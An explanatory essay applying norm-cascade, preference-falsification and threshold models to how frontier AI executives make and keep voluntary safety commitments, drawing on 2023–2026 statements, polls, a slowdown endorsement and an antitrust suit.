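# How norm cascades among executives affect AI safety commitments

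## What norms, cascades and AI safety commitments are

A norm cascade is a rapid change in what a group considers acceptable, in which each person who adopts the new position makes it easier for others to follow. Legal scholars and political scientists developed the idea to explain changes across whole societies and among states. It may also matter among the few executives who lead the companies building the most capable AI systems. These executives decide how long to test a model, when to release it and whether to hold it back, and most of the safety promises that limit those choices are voluntary. Whether they keep the promises therefore depends partly on what they think their peers accept. A chief executive who has promised to run a safety test has more reason to do so, even if it delays a release by a month, when they expect rivals, employees and reporters to treat skipping it as a disgrace.

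### The basic terms

A norm is a shared expectation about what people in a group do and should do, which the group maintains through approval and disapproval. In *Social Norms and Social Roles*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1996) illustrates this with a littering experiment by the social psychologist Robert Cialdini, who put flyers under the windshield wipers of parked cars. Some drivers walking to their cars saw Cialdini's helper, posing as a stranger, pick up a fast-food bag from the street and put it in a trashcan. Almost none of those who then noticed the flyer threw it on the ground, compared with more than a third of the drivers who had not seen this. Saying that the drivers who saw the helper "preferred" trashcans would explain very little.

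According to Sunstein, a person's choice depends on how good the option is in itself and on how choosing it affects their reputation and their view of themselves. A change of norm alters the effects on reputation and self-image, so it can change behaviour even when the option itself is as good as before. For example, after a rival calls early releases reckless, releasing an AI model a month early may bring in the same revenue as before, but the release will look different.

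Preference falsification, a term that the economist Timur Kuran coined in 1987, means saying in public something other than what one privately wants, because of social pressure. A dinner guest who praises a dish she could barely swallow is doing it. (Keeping quiet about the dish would be self-censorship, which is a milder thing.)

A single comment from a bystander can ease this kind of pressure. Sunstein (2019), in *The Social Science Behind How Change Happens*, recalls seeing an older law professor stroke a student's hair in a corridor at Columbia Law School in the late 1980s. The student did not object. After Sunstein remarked that the professor's behaviour was inappropriate, she felt able to give her real opinion, though only to Sunstein and only in private, according to Research Live's *Breaking free*.

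The result in a group is often pluralistic ignorance, in which most members privately reject a position but wrongly believe that most of the others accept it. For example, when a lecturer asks for questions after a confusing lecture, every student may be lost, but each sees the others looking calm and concludes that he or she alone didn't follow. Drinking at college is a well-studied case. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) reports that most students believe their peers are more comfortable with campus drinking than they are themselves. Pluralistic ignorance requires that the group share the mistake. Miller (2023) contrasts it with the false consensus effect, in which a person assumes that other people are more like him or her than they really are.

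Preference falsification can occur without pluralistic ignorance. Subjects of a hated government may all cheer at a parade while knowing that their neighbours are faking too. They cheer because they fear punishment. They already know what others privately think, so news of it would change nothing. The difference matters for any group of silent doubters because it determines whether the others learn anything new when one of them speaks frankly.

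An everyday norm cascade can happen at a formal meeting in a hot room. Everyone keeps their jacket on because everyone else does. Then one person takes theirs off, two more follow, and ten minutes later the last person in a jacket looks too formal.

A common shock, an outside event that moves many people at once, can look like a cascade even when nobody is copying anyone else. When rain starts, people all along a street open their umbrellas within a minute without following each other. This explanation is hard to rule out among AI executives. When the leaders of four rival labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours in September 2026, all four were already under the same pressures. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists these pressures as unpopular data centers, public fear of catastrophe, and legislators who saw a chance for political gain 51 days before an election.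 Copying and shock can also work together, when a shock brings several people close to speaking and the boldest of them prompts the rest.

### Where the idea comes from

Sunstein introduced the term "norm cascade" in a 1995 lecture at the University of Chicago, which became the 1996 paper. He argues that people often display views they don't hold, so an arrangement that looks solid may have few real supporters, and a small shock can bring it down. He calls people who try to exploit this fragility "norm entrepreneurs". If they succeed, they start a "norm bandwagon", in which expressing the new view becomes easier, so more people express it, which makes it easier still, until a tipping point when the holdouts attract disapproval. Sunstein used "norm cascade" for the rapid shift that results, but the term now usually covers the mechanism too.

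Sunstein's examples include the attack on apartheid, the fall of Communism, the rise of feminism and the election of Ronald Reagan. Not all of them fit well. An election, for instance, is a poor example of people becoming willing to say in public what they had been hiding, because voters choose in secret.

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink took the term "norm cascade" from Sunstein and used it for the middle stage of a norm's life cycle, between emergence and internalisation.

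During emergence, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade a critical mass of states, usually from inside an organisation that gives them a platform. Because the old norm is still in force, they may have to violate it, as suffragettes did when they chained themselves to fences and broke windows. During the cascade, governments adopt the norm largely because other governments have. They want to look legitimate, to belong and to be well thought of, and early adopters press them with praise, censure and sometimes sanctions. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore reject the word "contagion" as too passive. During internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm, and training and habit keep it going. Few people now debate whether women should vote, for example.

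A tipping point separates a norm's emergence from its cascade, and Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest that it rarely comes before about one-third of states have adopted the norm. Their main case is women's suffrage. After the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, it took more than eighty years for twenty states, roughly a third of those in existence in 1930, to give women the vote. Some forty-eight countries did so in the next twenty years. Every country that acted before 1930 had faced strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but countries later acted without such pressure. The campaign against land mines ran much faster. By May 1997, 60 states, again about a third, supported a ban, and 124 had joined the treaty by that December.

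The one-third figure has limited support. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledged that nobody had yet explained why norms tip or found a way to predict when one will. They also examined only two cases, both norms that succeeded, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often a norm reaches one-third adoption and then stalls.

The one-third threshold is hard to apply to AI because a third of the world's states is dozens of governments, while a third of four leading AI companies is only one or two companies. The paper's idea of a "critical state", one whose absence would compromise the purpose of the norm, is more useful here. France and Britain mattered to the land-mine ban because both produced land mines, and South Africa under Nelson Mandela mattered because of its moral standing. The United States refused to sign, and the norm spread anyway. It is much less clear that a norm of slowing down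 AI could survive a similar refusal. Almost every leading company is critical, because if one continues at full speed, the others fall behind without making AI much safer.

Cascades can spread bad norms as well as good ones. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that people who promote a norm always think it is good, and that norms of racial superiority once had sincere promoters. A norm of releasing AI systems quickly can spread among AI companies in the same way as a norm of caution.

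### What AI companies promise

A frontier developer, or frontier lab, is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models in existence. The American ones at the centre of the 2026 debate are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind; and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. The standard is relative, so a company can drop out of the category just because others move ahead.

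A safety commitment is a public promise by an AI company to test, restrict, delay or disclose something in order to reduce risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed a pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that includes most of the common types of commitment, as ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* describes.

The companies promised to assess the risks of their models before and during training, and when deploying them. This includes red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model to find out what harm it can do. They promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below them. Such a threshold is often a capability limit, meaning that the company names a dangerous ability in advance, such as helping an amateur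 make a biological weapon, and strengthens its safeguards if a model shows that ability. They also promised to publish what their models can and cannot do, and to let outsiders take part in the red-teaming.

Outside evaluation can go much further than that. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving independent evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

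The Seoul pledge is weak because it is voluntary, and because the companies set their own thresholds and kept the right to change their approach as the science develops. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared this with the drug industry, where a regulator decides whether a product goes on sale. Executives from Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were still making voluntary pledges in 2026, according to the Tom's Hardware headline *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

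### Statement, policy and practice

What an executive says, what the company writes into policy and what the company does are easy to confuse. Sunstein describes an invented Californian, John Jones, who supports mandatory recycling but does not recycle, and is mildly embarrassed about it. Anyone who estimated how much people recycle by asking people like Jones for their views would be badly wrong.

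Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a statement when he called the proposal for resident evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same. The proposal becomes policy once OpenAI signs terms that fix what the evaluators may see and publish. It becomes practice once the evaluators are in the building and someone shows them information that is awkward for the company.

Evidence is scarcer for written policies than for public statements, and scarcest for what companies do in practice. Anyone can read a statement within minutes. Written policies are dated, so readers can compare versions. Practice is mostly hidden from outsiders, who learn about it from incidents, leaks and whatever evaluators may publish. Because statements are the easiest to observe, it is tempting to measure a cascade by counting them, but they also take executives the least effort to make.

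For a similar reason, Finnemore and Sikkink distinguish a norm from the behaviour it should affect. They point out that the United States kept using land mines in South Korea but felt obliged to explain why, which would have been unnecessary without a norm against mines. Similarly, an AI company that drops a safeguard and publishes a careful justification shows that the norm still has some influence. If a company drops one without explanation and nobody complains, that is better evidence that the norm has gone.

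### Why executives are an unusual group

Cascade theory developed from the study of crowds, in which no single person matters much and most people can see only their neighbours. The leaders of AI companies are few and extremely visible. Musk answered Amodei's essay of September 2026 within an hour, and all four companies had taken a public position by that evening. With so few leaders, statistical regularities are nearly useless, and much depends on personality and old feuds. Pluralistic ignorance also persists. Executives see everything the others say in public, but they can still misjudge what the others privately think, because those statements are also meant for investors, regulators, employees and customers.

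AI executives are also competitors. Someone who takes off a jacket in a hot meeting loses nothing if the others keep theirs on, but a company that delays a model while its rivals carry on may lose customers and staff. As ABC News observes, each of the leading labs could in theory slow down whenever it liked, but competition, profit and a White House anxious to stay ahead of China all push the other way. Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for stock-market listings that could set records, though OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would not go public that year while it worked on safety. An executive may therefore privately favour caution but see that acting on it alone would put the company at a disadvantage. Learning that rivals have the same doubts would make the executive feel less alone, but the disadvantage of acting alone would remain.

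Most groups can discuss a new norm openly, but rival companies that agree to compete less risk a lawsuit under competition law. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four paying users of AI chatbots sued the four companies on September 18, 2026, over an alleged agreement to slow down. The plaintiffs object to the companies slowing down together, not to any company doing so by its own decision. Their lawyers built the complaint from the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). (The Sherman Act is the main American antitrust statute.) The plaintiffs see a deal in the same statements that a sociologist might call a cascade and a sceptic might attribute to a common shock.

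Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep newcomers out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also opposed a formal exemption, though many would welcome guidance from the enforcement agencies. Until such guidance exists, executives have a reason to signal to each other through essays and posts instead of negotiating directly, which probably makes their public statements more frequent and vaguer.

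The first question is how one executive's statement changes what the others treat as acceptable, and whether that change reaches written policies and release decisions. The second is whether a safety norm can form as fast as one collapses, since a single company can break a norm of restraint in an afternoon, but several competitors have to believe that the others are sincere before one can form.

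## Why executives keep doubts to themselves

One executive's frankness can free others to speak only if they have been holding something back. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, worked out when people will hide their views, as part of explaining why revolutions surprise even well-informed people. In September 1977 the CIA studied Iran and judged the Shah's position very secure, but sixteen months later the monarchy was gone. Kuran's explanation is that a great many Iranians had hidden their opposition from the authorities, and so from each other.

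### A model of one person's choice

In Kuran's model a person takes a public position, y, which is in practice either 0 (for the government) or 1 (for the opposition). The person also has a private preference, x, anywhere between 0 and 1, which is the position he or she would take in a secret ballot. The value of a public position to that person is the sum of two terms:

V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

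R is reputational utility, which is what a person gains or loses because other people know their public position. It grows with the share of people who publicly hold the same position, since people who back a movement give each other company, support and a sense of importance. N is the utility of integrity, which is highest when the person's public position matches their private one and falls as the gap between them widens.

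Kuran leaves the exact functions open, so this example uses made-up numbers to illustrate the trade-off. Suppose reputation is worth 10 points multiplied by the share of people on the same side, and integrity is worth 6 points multiplied by closeness (1 minus the distance between x and y). Take a woman whose private opposition to the government is close to the maximum, at x = 0.9. If she expects only 10% of people to oppose it publicly, supporting it gives her 9 points for reputation and 0.6 for integrity, a total of 9.6. Opposing it gives her 1 and 5.4, a total of 6.4, so she publicly supports it.

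With these numbers, a person changes sides once the opposition's expected share exceeds 0.8 − 0.6x. The woman changes at 26%, and someone in the middle (x = 0.5) changes at 50%. A person who sincerely loves the government (x = 0) changes only at 80%, because joining the opposition would compromise their integrity the most. In Kuran's account, this is why the people most opposed to a new position give in last, and why some of the Shah's supporters stayed loyal at great risk even after he had fallen. An earlier theory by Gordon Tullock had no integrity term, so under it everyone in the example would change sides at 50%.

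### What an AI executive stands to lose

For the head of an AI company, 0 stands for publicly expressing confidence in the current pace and 1 for saying openly that the industry is moving too fast. The executive's reputation depends on several audiences, which don't all want the same thing.

Investors mostly reward confidence. AI stocks fell after Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, as Sunil (2026) reported in *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown*. Roughly 40% of the stock market depended on the AI story by that summer, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so many people's investments depended on executives staying optimistic. But the fall is weak evidence that investors penalize individual executives for voicing doubts. Anthropic had not yet listed its shares, and the leaders of three rivals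 endorsed the call within hours, so nobody can tell which statement investors were reacting to.

Government customers can punish disagreement more directly. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and forfeited the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review of nine companies by a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks. Anthropic was refusing a demand rather than voicing doubts, but every other executive could see that it lost the contract. In China the pressure can be blunter still. The Chinese government told the AI company DeepSeek not to engage with the media without approval, so the silence of its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, is almost no evidence of what he thinks.

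Recruits may give executives a reason to voice their doubts. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a late-2026 survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A chief executive who laughs at the risk could struggle to hire them. Rivals, the last audience, may be the least forgiving, because they can repeat an executive's doubts to customers while they keep building AI themselves.

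The integrity term is the discomfort of saying what one does not believe. It ought to be enormous for someone who thinks the product might kill everyone. But executives seldom have to say that the product is harmless. They can usually talk about the benefits and leave out the risks, and this self-censorship hurts less than lying.

Kuran assumes that people between the two camps get no reputational reward, because political parties treat free-thinkers harshly. He calls this an extreme simplification, and it doesn't fit AI executives, because much of what they say falls between the camps. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause. As the Future of Life Institute points out, all of these endorsements depended on several well-resourced companies in several countries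 stopping together on verifiable terms, and no company offered to go first. Both an executive who badly wants a pause and one who is confident that the conditions will never be met could give such an endorsement.

He also assumes that each person ignores the effect of a statement on the outcome, because one voice among millions changes nothing. The head of a frontier developer can't assume that. Speaking might bring on a slowdown, or a clumsy law, or a loss of ground to China, and any of these could matter more to the speaker than reputation does. Some silence is therefore strategy, from people who aren't afraid of disapproval at all. (It looks the same from outside.)

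Leaders also hide doubts because followers take their cue from them. Ayatollah Khomeini publicly declared that the monarchy was about to collapse, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would probably survive. A founder who tells staff that the safety problem is solvable may be hiding similar doubts.

### How to detect a hidden view

The cleanest way to measure how much people hide their doubts is to ask them the same question with and without their names attached and compare the answers. Petition signatures offer a rough version of this comparison. Of the 1,134 AI company employees who signed a July 2026 letter about pacing, 267 (nearly a quarter) withheld their names, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). This shows only that they wanted to avoid exposure, not what they say at work.

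Anonymity is hard to provide in a small group. AIWI, a whistleblower-support group, is surveying staff at six frontier labs and relies on its recruitment method to confirm that respondents work there without exposing them. A survey of four chief executives could not be anonymous, because colleagues could guess who gave which answer.

A list experiment hides each person's answer even from the researcher. Suppose a researcher randomly splits 200 chief executives into two groups of 100. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I read a newspaper most days", and each person reports only how many are true. The second group does the same with those four statements plus a sensitive one, "I think AI companies are moving too fast." If the first group averages 2.1 and the second averages 2.5, the difference of 0.4 means that about 40% of the second group agree with the sensitive statement.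 If only 15% of a third group of 100 agree with it when asked directly, the gap of 25 percentage points is an estimate of how many are hiding the view.

This protection makes the estimate much less precise. If individual counts typically vary by about one statement, the 40% has a margin of error of about 28 points, and the 25-point gap could be due to chance. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 3,000 people per group, so the method could work on managers across an industry but never on the people who run frontier labs. It also fails for anyone to whom all five statements apply, because answering "five" reveals their secret.

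For those few, documents are more useful. Private messages disclosed in a lawsuit can be good evidence because the writer didn't expect the public to read them. But the writer may still have been trying to reassure a co-founder or win over a donor, and lawyers choose which messages to show. Testimony in open court, by contrast, is as public as a speech. Elon Musk was testifying against a competitor when he told jurors in his case against Altman that AI "could kill us all".

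People also speak more freely after leaving a job, when their employer no longer has a hold over them. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to Fortune (2026). But unhappy people are more likely to leave, so their views may not be typical of those who stay. Kuran also warns about relying on memory. After a revolution succeeds, many people backdate their loss of faith in the old regime because an early conversion now looks good. An executive who says in 2027 that he had always wanted to slow down would need to support that claim with something he wrote in 2024.

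### What polls of chief executives found

In the best-known poll, from June 2023, Yale's Chief Executive Leadership Institute surveyed 119 chief executives at an online event. Forty-two percent said that AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years, which Yale's Jeffrey Sonnenfeld called "pretty dark and alarming" (Egan, *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*). Of all respondents, 34% chose ten years, 8% chose five, and 58% said it could never happen and that they were not worried (Fortune, 2023).

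The 42 percent amounts to 50 of 119 people, who had accepted an invitation to an event honouring Steven Spielberg. The full group included the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola, whose companies mostly buy AI rather than build it. The wording also matters, because a person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can honestly agree that AI has "the potential" to cause it.

Executives who praised AI in public and said in the poll that it could destroy humanity may have been sincere both times. About 87% of the executives at the same event rejected the idea that the opportunity in AI was "overstated", according to Chief Executive. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% of them must have thought both that AI could destroy humanity and that its promise was real. So the poll does not prove falsification, even though the names of the worried executives stayed secret,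 as Futurism noted, while business leaders in general were talking AI up.

The Conference Board and the Business Council surveyed 142 chief executives in early February 2026, and 60% named AI or new technology as a top concern, up from 53% the quarter before. Axios' *Even the CEOs are worried about AI now* (2026) reports that AI topped the list for the first time since the question began in 2024. These are worries about business, and overall confidence rose in the same survey. According to the World Economic Forum (2026), half of the 640 chief executives polled by the consultancy BCG said that their own job security depended on getting AI right in 2026. Those executives have a reason to sound keen on AI whatever they think of it.

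*Behind closed doors, our top CEOs say Trump is bad for business* (Sonnenfeld and Henriques, 2025) describes an off-the-record forum of mostly Republican chief executives. Many had been willing to support the president but were increasingly questioning who benefited from his policies. This fits Kuran's account well, and it concerns the same kind of people as the AI polls. However, the hosts decided what to pass on, and the rules barred direct quotation, so readers must trust their summary.

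### Which AI leaders talk about extreme risk

Nobody can poll the heads of frontier labs anonymously, but researchers can collect what these leaders have said over the years. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) did this for seven companies in July 2025. It covers whether companies and their leaders publicly recognise that AI could cause catastrophic harm, and how often and how specifically they discuss that risk.

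Anthropic's leaders regularly discussed catastrophic or existential risks from AI, and OpenAI's leaders sometimes did. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun, then the chief scientist, argued most strongly against such fears, which LeCun called "complete B.S." DeepSeek's leaders did not discuss the subject. Zhipu, another Chinese company, did not mention it in corporate communications, but its chief executive signed an international statement that AI may pose catastrophic or even existential risks.

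Public statements about extreme risks can differ even within a company. Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discussed these risks in interviews, while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Elon Musk had warned about AI since 2014, but his company xAI said nothing about extreme risks. These differences suggest that the audience matters, since a scientist talking to a podcast host faces different rewards from a chief executive addressing shareholders. It's also possible that Pichai and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, simply disagree.

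The institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes, so its reviewers may treat talk of catastrophe as a virtue. A more basic problem for detecting hidden views is that the indicator records public statements, which don't distinguish executives who keep their worries private from those who aren't worried.

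Three of the four American lab leaders were open with each other about their fear of extinction from AI. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023, which puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wrote that such concerns can be difficult to voice, and that they wanted to create common knowledge of how many people shared them. Musk is not among the listed signatories, but that year he signed an open letter calling for a pause. Pluralistic ignorance about the danger itself was therefore over by mid-2023, at least among these four. They could still misjudge how much money and market share the others would give up to reduce it.

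### Is the alarm sincere?

Kuran's equation does not specify which position is popular, so falsification can run in either direction: a leader can hide worry behind confidence or indifference behind worry. Kuran similarly observes that new regimes distrust their own supporters after a revolution, with some reason, because people who privately preferred the old order also joined the winning side. Once four lab leaders had endorsed a slower pace, a fifth who thought the idea silly had a motive to keep quiet.

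Critics say the fear was a performance from the start. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, says that warnings of extreme risk are often "distraction tactics". He believes that some large companies exaggerate them to win regulations that would shut out smaller competitors. Others see the warnings as a sales pitch. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the odds of human extinction within ten years above 10%. The post came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and commentators widely treated it as either a dreadful blunder or fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). If observers can't agree on whether a warning helps or hurts the company, they can't infer much about its sincerity from its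 effect.

Two things count against the view that fear of AI is an industry ploy to obtain regulation. First, the warnings came before there was much to sell. Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, and Altman said in 2015 that it would probably "lead to the end of the world", years before ChatGPT. Second, the companies with the most to gain from keeping others out mostly play the danger down. If the fear were a ploy, we would expect Zuckerberg and Pichai to take part. *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk* gathers the views of Big Tech leaders because reporters had paid them less attention than the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

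These replies argue well against the idea of an industry-wide plot, but they are weaker against the narrower charge that alarm benefits a company that markets itself as the careful one. Mensch also has an interest, since Mistral is one of the smaller competitors that new rules might burden. Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25%, and he may both believe that figure and benefit from stating it.

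The same executives Mensch accuses of inventing worry also face the accusation that they are hiding it. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who sat on the 2026 index's review panel, welcomed their gestures towards a slowdown but said they are "still not telling people how urgent the risk is", according to the Future of Life Institute.

A better test of sincerity is how much someone would lose by making a statement they didn't mean. Executives lose very little by signing a one-sentence declaration. Giving up a Pentagon contract is a substantial loss, so Anthropic's refusal is fairly strong evidence that its leaders cared about the uses they objected to, autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It is much weaker evidence of their views on extinction, because the dispute wasn't about that.

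### When a leader changes their mind

Altman's record looks like the strongest evidence of falsification among AI leaders. In 2023 he urged senators to require federal licences and outside audits. In 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, and wrote that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 update, *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement*, says he "appears to have tempered his warnings". By September 2026 he was endorsing a slower pace.

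All of these statements were public, so they show that Altman's public position (y) changed, but not what he privately believed (x). He may have grown less afraid as he watched people use the models, and then more afraid as the models improved. He may have held one view throughout and adjusted his public statements to the political mood in Washington. He may also have been answering different questions, since a person can think the danger is serious and still oppose a particular licensing scheme. Two public statements made ten years apart can't establish falsification, which requires comparing a public statement with a private one on the same question from about the same time.

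A company's tone can change when its leaders change, even if no one changes their mind. By July 2026 the institute found that Meta was putting more emphasis on catastrophic risk. LeCun had left in November 2025. Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's superintelligence work, had warned before he joined that rogue actors could use such systems to engineer bioweapons.

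## How a few public statements can tip a group

Most people who hide a doubt would stop hiding it if enough others spoke first. One executive might criticise the industry's pace before any peer did, another only after three peers had, and another never. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before they do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) showed how to calculate from a group's thresholds how far a change will spread, and found that two groups with almost the same thresholds can end up with very different numbers of people acting. Kuran later derived thresholds from the trade-off between reputation and integrity, but the calculation is the same whatever their source.

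### Eight executives

Suppose eight executives privately think the AI industry is moving too fast, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 7 and 8. We can find how many will end up saying so publicly by counting those already speaking, adding everyone else whose threshold is no higher than that number, and repeating until nobody new joins.

| Round | Already speaking | Who joins | Now speaking |
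|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | threshold 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | threshold 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | threshold 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | both with threshold 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | threshold 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | nobody | 6 |

Six of the eight executives end up speaking and two hold out. The executive with a threshold of 7 sees only six speakers. The one with a threshold of 8 has only seven colleagues, so would stay silent even if all seven spoke.

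Suppose the executive with a threshold of 1 becomes slightly more cautious, perhaps because her company is about to sell shares, and needs to hear two others first. The boldest executive speaks, but nobody is willing to be second. One person speaks instead of six, although the average threshold has risen only from 3.5 to about 3.6. A reporter who would have described an industry in revolt would now describe one eccentric executive.

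Granovetter makes the same point with 100 people in a square, whose thresholds for joining a riot run from 0 to 99. One person breaks a window, the next joins, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, one person breaks a window and the other 99 watch. Newspapers would call the first crowd radicals and blame the second incident on "a demented troublemaker", but the crowds differ only in one person's threshold. Inferring what people privately want from what a group ends up doing is therefore risky.

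The more cautious group of executives can still tip. If the boldest one persuades a colleague with a threshold of 2 to sign a joint letter, two people speak at once. The other executive with a threshold of 2 then joins them, followed by both with a threshold of 3 and the one with a threshold of 4, which brings the total to six. This is a good reason to collect signatures privately before publishing anything.

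### The update rule

Granovetter writes the counting procedure as a single equation:

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

Here r(t) is the share of the group that has acted by round t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. In the original example, three of the eight executives are speaking after round 3. Five have thresholds of 3 or less, so five are speaking after round 4. The process stops at an equilibrium, where F(r) = r.

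A group can have more than one equilibrium. Among the more cautious executives, the number speaking publicly stops at one if they all start out silent, but it would also stay at six if a joint letter raised it to that level.

The spread of thresholds can matter more than their average. Granovetter considers crowds of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds cluster tightly, only about six people riot. When their standard deviation (a measure of spread) passes roughly 12.2, nearly 100 do. A more varied crowd has more people willing to start, and they can draw in people whose thresholds are near the average.

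Chance also affects whether a group tips. Suppose a city has equal numbers of people at every threshold from 0% to 99%, and crowds of 100 form at random. About 37% of the crowds contain nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14% contain exactly one such person but nobody willing to be second. Over half the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, even though everyone would riot in a crowd with the city's full mix of thresholds. Similarly, a year without a cascade in an industry may reflect little more than who happened to hold the top jobs.

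### Running the example backwards

In the original group of eight executives, six are speaking. If each keeps speaking only while the number of other supporters meets his or her threshold, the group can lose its boldest member without losing anyone else. When that executive leaves the industry, the remaining five each see four others. None of them needs more than four, so all five keep speaking.

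If the first two speakers leave together, four remain and each sees three others. The executive with a threshold of 4 stops speaking. The remaining three each see two others, so the two with a threshold of 3 stop as well. The last executive needs two others and sees none, so that executive also stops.

Who leaves matters as well as how many. If the executive with a threshold of 4 and one of those with a threshold of 3 drop out, the other four carry on, because none of them needs more than three others. The people who spoke first have the lowest thresholds, so losing them does the most damage.

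Granovetter calls this kind of unravelling a "reverse bandwagon". The example assumes that a person needs as many others speaking out to continue as to start, which may be wrong. Retracting a public warning is more embarrassing than never giving one, so supporters could be less likely to drop out than they are in the example.

### When some people count for more

So far, every speaker has counted equally. Granovetter also considers a case where friends count double. A man who will riot once half the crowd has joined stays out if 48 of 100 people are rioting. But if 20 of the 100 are his friends, and 15 of those friends are rioting, he perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins.

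In Kuran's version each person has a fixed weight that reflects their influence in society. A lieutenant stationed in the capital has a larger weight than a peasant in a remote region. The state of public opinion is the weighted sum

Y = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

where each y is one person's public position (1 for the opposition), and the weights add up to 1. People respond to the weighted share of opposition they expect, so a small but influential minority can carry out a revolution.

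Weights can matter a great deal in a small group. In the more cautious group, only the boldest executive spoke. If that executive counts as two people, both colleagues with a threshold of 2 join at once, which brings the weighted count to four. That is enough for the next three to join, which brings the count to seven, and the last two follow. All eight now speak, including the one whose threshold of 8 could not be met before.

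Expectations can also start a cascade on their own. In one of Kuran's diagrams, everyone publicly supports the government and the tipping point is 20%. If people come to believe that 19% of the public opposes the government, fewer than 19% will actually oppose it, and opposition falls back to zero. If they believe 21% does, opposition grows until it is unanimous. In another diagram, the tipping point is 50%. Both societies look equally calm because everyone publicly supports the government, but the first is much closer to revolution. Kuran calls this hidden potential a "latent bandwagon".

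Discontent alone does not tip a group. In one of Kuran's examples, a fifth of the population privately wants complete change, but nobody says so.

### East Germany in 1989

In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran explains the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe the same way as the fall of the Shah. People's silence had made weak governments look invincible, and even the leaders of the uprisings were surprised, because nobody could see how many others were ready to follow a first protester.

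The best-known figures come from Leipzig, where East Germans marched on Mondays after prayers for peace. According to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*, around 1,200 people gathered at St Nicholas Church on September 4, 1989. The city's Museum in der Runden Ecke puts the march of *September 25, 1989* at about 5,000 people and that of *October 2, 1989* at up to 20,000. *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig (October 9, 1989)*, from the archive German History in Documents and Images, gives 70,000 for that day, and the archive's *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)* gives an estimated 250,000.

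These counts are rough, because the authorities kept correspondents out of Leipzig on October 9 and the Los Angeles Times' *70,000 Join Protests in E. Germany* gave a combined figure for three cities that day. Even so, growth from 5,000 people to a quarter of a million in four weeks is what a threshold model would predict once the early gaps have closed.

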